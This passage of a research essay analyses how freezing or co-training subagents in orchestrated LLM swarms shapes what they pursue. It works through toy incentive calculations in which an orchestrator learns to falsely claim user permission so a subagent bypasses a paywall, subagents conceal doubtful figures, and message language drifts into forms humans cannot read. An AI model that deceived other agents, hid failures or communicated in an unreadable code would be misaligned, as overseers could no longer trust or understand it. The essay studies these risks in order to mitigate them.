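Hong et al. and Xu et al. measured how well their co-trained teams performed, but they didn't test whether a subagent would accept a worse result on its own subtask to improve a sibling's, or whether it treated copies of itself differently from other models. We can't infer either behaviour from better team scores, since those could come entirely from better searching. The claim that co-training on outcomes makes instances favour one another's results therefore rests on the derivation from the update rule, not on an experiment with language models.

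## How far does freezing limit what the subagents pursue?

Freezing keeps the subagents' weights fixed, so the current training run puts no selection pressure on the subagents, although their reports still affect the orchestrator's reward and updates. Frozen subagents can have aims beyond their own subtasks. These aims can come from the checkpoint's earlier training or from the orchestrator's instructions, which freezing doesn't control. They can also appear if the developer switches to a newer checkpoint or deploys different weights.

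### What the checkpoint learned earlier

Moonshot takes K2.5's subagents from intermediate checkpoints of the policy it is training on long tool-use tasks. In the BrowseComp tests, each subagent could take up to 100 steps, while the orchestrator was limited to 15. A model needs some foresight to search for that long, because early steps may help only much later, and freezing preserves whatever foresight the checkpoint already has.

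*Kimi K2.5* doesn't specify whether these checkpoints had already trained as orchestrators. If they had, they learned in that role from the results of whole rollouts. Earlier training affects what the subagents pursue if it rewarded results beyond a single subtask and the resulting habits appear under a subagent's prompt. A model that keeps good notes for its own search may still not help the other subagents.

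Freezing doesn't change such habits. If the checkpoint leaves useful notes for its siblings in 30% of subtasks, a frozen subagent will keep doing so at that rate as long as its instructions stay the same. Co-training on the final outcome would raise the rate if the notes help the team, while co-training only on local ratings would lower it if the notes take effort away from the subtask. Training subagents on local ratings might therefore make them more narrowly focused than freezing them would.

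Jha, Faria and colleagues (2026) observed both pressures in *s3*, in teams of four small language models that share weights and have no orchestrator. Each agent receives a private number, and the team succeeds if any agent submits all four numbers in order. Sending a number helps only the other agents. With a shared reward, the teams reached 93% success, and by the end of training, in about 80% of teams, every agent broadcast its number exactly once. When each agent earned a reward only for its own list, many agents learned never to send their number, and success was 13%.

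This supports the prediction, untested in the larger search teams, that a shared reward trains instances to help one another. It also suggests a drawback of purely local rewards. A subagent with a good local judge would still deliver its report, but it might stop volunteering anything else. The task is very simple, though, and Jha and colleagues trained each version only once.

### Subagents that inherit the orchestrator's training

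The orchestrator's reward covers the whole rollout, so freezing the subagents does not make the orchestrator myopic. If the developer then replaces the subagents with a checkpoint of that orchestrator, the new subagents may be non-myopic from the start.

Suppose a subagent goes beyond its subtask to serve the user's wider goal 5% of the time, and each round of orchestrator training closes a fifth of the remaining gap between that rate and 100%. The rate among subagents rises to 24% after the developer first renews them, 39% after the second renewal and 51% after the third. If the orchestrator's habits don't carry over to subagent prompts, the rate stays at 5% however often the developer renews the subagents.

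So replacing frozen subagents with a newer checkpoint can affect what they pursue if that checkpoint has trained as an orchestrator and the behavior it learned carries over to subtasks. Subagents from a separate network that has never played that role have no such behavior to carry over. Moonshot replaced small subagents with larger ones during training, but *Kimi K2.5* doesn't specify whether the larger ones had any orchestrator training. A developer could test for carry-over by giving the old and new checkpoints the same subtasks and comparing how often each goes beyond its instructions.

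### One set of weights in deployment

A developer can also train the orchestrator with frozen subagents and then use its final weights in both roles. The deployed subagents would then have all of the orchestrator's training, even though the subagents used in training were never updated.

Moonshot's documents don't settle whether it does this. *Kimi K2.5* calls the subagents in its tests "K2.5-based", which could mean the final weights or an earlier checkpoint. *Agent Swarm Capabilities*, a Moonshot help page, attributes the upgraded swarm of April 2026 to a newer model, K2.6, but doesn't specify which weights the subagents run on after training.

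Moonshot AI has since announced a model with 2.8 trillion parameters in *Kimi K3* (2026). Its later help page, *Agent Swarm*, offers a "K3 Swarm" and still names PARL as the training method. According to third-party research notes, also titled *Kimi K3*, Moonshot trained nine expert models with reinforcement learning and then distilled them into one model by training it to reproduce what the experts do. If one of those experts was an orchestrator, the final model could carry that expert's habits into every role. This third-party account of the training needs confirming.

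For other developers, the easiest choice is to reuse the orchestrator's weights for the subagents. Moonshot released one post-trained checkpoint of K2.5, and anyone who builds a swarm from it will probably run every role on that checkpoint. The model may still behave differently as a subagent, because its prompt assigns it a different role. Reuse affects what the subagents pursue only to the extent that the orchestrator's habits carry over when the prompt changes.

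Keeping the frozen checkpoint in deployment would avoid the problem. In a small installation, this could double the memory needed for weights. A large installation already runs many copies of the model, and some of them could run the frozen checkpoint instead.

### Wider aims in the instructions

Even if the subagents' weights never change, the orchestrator can give them wider aims. K2.5's orchestrator writes each subagent's system prompt, including its role and its boundaries. In one example on Moonshot's help page, the swarm reviews a product launch plan, with one subagent acting as a sceptical investor and another as a head of customer success. The same system therefore produces subagents that argue for different things.

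The subagents may also treat these instructions as having a user's authority. In an example from *Kimi K2.5*, the orchestrator divides 24 hours of game video among 32 subagents. One subagent's reasoning starts with "The user wants me to analyze", although the orchestrator wrote the request. The subagents can also influence the orchestrator after their own contexts end, because they save files that it reads later.

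Training can teach the orchestrator which wording gets a frozen subagent to act. Suppose a table needs a figure from behind a paywall, and getting it raises the team's chance of success from 0.50 to 0.60. The subagent bypasses the paywall 10% of the time when given a plain request, and 60% of the time when the orchestrator claims that the user has permission.

| Instruction | Subagent complies | Team succeeds |
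|---|---|---|
| Plain request | 10% | 0.50 + 0.10 × 0.10 = 0.51 |
| Request with a false claim of permission | 60% | 0.50 + 0.60 × 0.10 = 0.56 |

The outcome reward favours the false claim, although nobody intended to reward deception. Because the subagent is frozen, its weakness stays the same throughout training, which gives the orchestrator time to find it. Co-training on the outcome alone wouldn't help, since it would reward the subagent for complying too.

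This matters when a wider aim raises the orchestrator's reward and the frozen subagents will act on it. More capable subagents may follow complicated instructions more reliably, so the problem could grow as subagents improve. A developer can limit the problem by writing the system prompts in advance and letting the orchestrator write only the subtask, or by having another model check the orchestrator's instructions.

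### The language of the messages

A frozen subagent responds usefully only to language its checkpoint can already interpret. If the orchestrator starts using "revenue" to mean profit, the subagent will look up the wrong figure and the score will fall. Two co-trained roles could both adopt the new meaning and still fill in the table correctly, but people reading their messages would misunderstand them.

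Researchers saw changes like this in much smaller networks. *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training* (Sullivan and Koller, 2026) describes two of the older experiments. In 2018, Mordatch and Abbeel found that agents trained from scratch invented language-like codes out of abstract symbols. In 2020, Lazaridou and colleagues found that the meanings of words shifted when language models learned to play communication games together. *Xeno-Interpretability* (2026) describes another experiment, by Lee, Cho and Kiela, in which agents started with human language but drifted substantially from it when the reward depended only on the task.

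Sullivan and Koller explain why outcome rewards allow this. They measure language drift by the Kullback–Leibler divergence of a model's text from human text, which grows when the model assigns very low probability to text that people would write. They prove that this divergence has no upper limit when training rewards only correct final answers, but is bounded when a model learns from a fixed set of examples. They study a single model's reasoning, but a subagent's report is similar because an outcome reward constrains it only through its effect on the final answer.

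They also prove that any limit on drift lowers the highest reward a model can reach. But their measure counts growing certainty about the right answer as drift, so the proof doesn't show that readable messages must reduce performance. A model that almost never gave the wrong answers people sometimes give could score very high on drift even if every sentence were clear. There is some practical evidence of a tradeoff, though. Sullivan and Koller cite DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a reasoning model that mixed languages. A penalty for mixing improved readability but reduced performance.

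Measurements of how far the wording in co-trained language model teams drifts from ordinary English are hard to find. Jha and colleagues come closest, but their main results cover who sends messages and how often. Their prompt also includes an example broadcast, which may help keep the messages conventional.

Their reward could still encourage private abbreviations. A successful team earns

$$R = 1 - 0.25 \times \text{share of the token allowance used}$$

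If all eight teams in a group succeed, they differ only in token use. Dividing by the standard deviation then turns even small savings into large advantages. Pairing a trained agent with an untrained copy would show whether the trained agent's messages still make sense outside the team.

Freezing makes a private code less likely, but it doesn't guarantee that people can read the messages. Sullivan and Koller describe work by Zhu and colleagues, who used prompts to compress text into a form that people can't read but language models can. An orchestrator could learn to write instructions in this form for a frozen subagent, especially if the reward favours short messages. Renewal also weakens the constraint, because a new subagent copied from the orchestrator may already understand the orchestrator's altered language.

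Developers can limit drift under either design. *Multi-Agent Language Models* (2025) lists three remedies: a penalty for diverging from the original model, low-rank adaptation (training a small set of added weights), and freezing some layers. None of these remedies checks whether a word still means the same thing to the people who read it.

### The safety case for training subagents

A frozen subagent that hides its failures or follows bad instructions will keep doing so. Co-training could correct both behaviors, but only with suitable rewards.

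In the earlier example, a subagent gained by concealing that a figure had only a 30% chance of being right, because the reward counted correct cells and ignored wrong ones. If each wrong cell instead subtracts c from the reward, concealing the doubt yields 0.3 − 0.7c on average, while admitting it yields 0 because the orchestrator leaves the cell blank. Admitting the doubt then yields more reward when c is above 3/7, or about 0.43.

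An orchestrator trained alone can receive the same penalty, but it can leave out doubtful figures only if it can recognise them. Suppose 80% of a frozen subagent's figures come from good searches and are right 95% of the time, and the rest are guesses that are right 30% of the time. If a correct cell scores 1, a wrong cell scores −1 and a blank scores 0, including every figure gives an average of 0.64 per cell. If the subagent marked its guesses, the orchestrator could leave those cells blank and average 0.72. Training only the orchestrator can achieve that gain only by finding an instruction that makes the frozen subagent mark its guesses.

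Refusals need a separate reward. In the paywall example, complying raises the team's chance of success by 0.10, which adds 0.04 to the subagent's reward under M-GRPO's weights. M-GRPO also weights a judge's rating of the subtask at 0.5. If the judge gives 0.8 for the figure and 0 for a refusal, complying adds another 0.40. A penalty for complying would then have to exceed 0.44. Instructing the judge to rate justified refusals highly would be simpler. Training would also have to include enough bad instructions for the subagent to practise refusing them.

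These rewards could also go wrong. Zhang warns that when a trainer combines frequent ratings of intermediate steps with a single team score, the ratings usually outweigh the score. A subagent rewarded for admitting doubt might therefore mark nearly everything as doubtful. The trainer would have to check whether the subagent's doubts were justified instead of just counting them.

No published study seems to have trained subagents to admit failure or refuse an orchestrator's bad instructions and then compared them with frozen ones. The judge in Wu and colleagues' method could discourage misleading reports, but they measured task performance instead. Zhang's survey includes attacker–defender training for safety, but those models are opponents, not teammates. Zhang also found no method in which the orchestrator explicitly models how uncertain its subagents' claims are. Jha and colleagues saw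 agents trust unverified reports, and as a next step they propose training agents to track whether reports are justified.

The safety case for co-training is therefore plausible but untested. It also depends on rewarding admissions of failure and justified refusals, and the main co-training methods (M-GRPO, WideSeek-R1 and MATPO) reward neither.

### What each design changes

| Design | Rules out | Makes less likely | Leaves untouched |
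|---|---|---|---|
| Same frozen subagents in training and deployment | New habits in the subagents' weights | A private code between the roles | Aims from earlier training or from instructions; hidden failures |
| Frozen subagents, later renewed from the orchestrator or replaced by it in deployment | Direct rewards for the subagents' own text | A private code, until the weights change | Transfer of the orchestrator's habits; aims from instructions |
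| Co-training on local ratings only | Direct rewards for helping siblings, if the judge sees only the report | Existing habits of helping siblings at the subtask's expense | Aims from instructions; hidden failures that the judge misses |
| Co-training on the final outcome | None of these problems | Withholding information that the team needs | Drift in language; deception or bad instructions that raise the score |
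| Co-training with added rewards for honesty and justified refusals | None of these problems | Hidden failures and obedience to bad instructions, if the rewards work | Drift in language; the orchestrator's own incentives |
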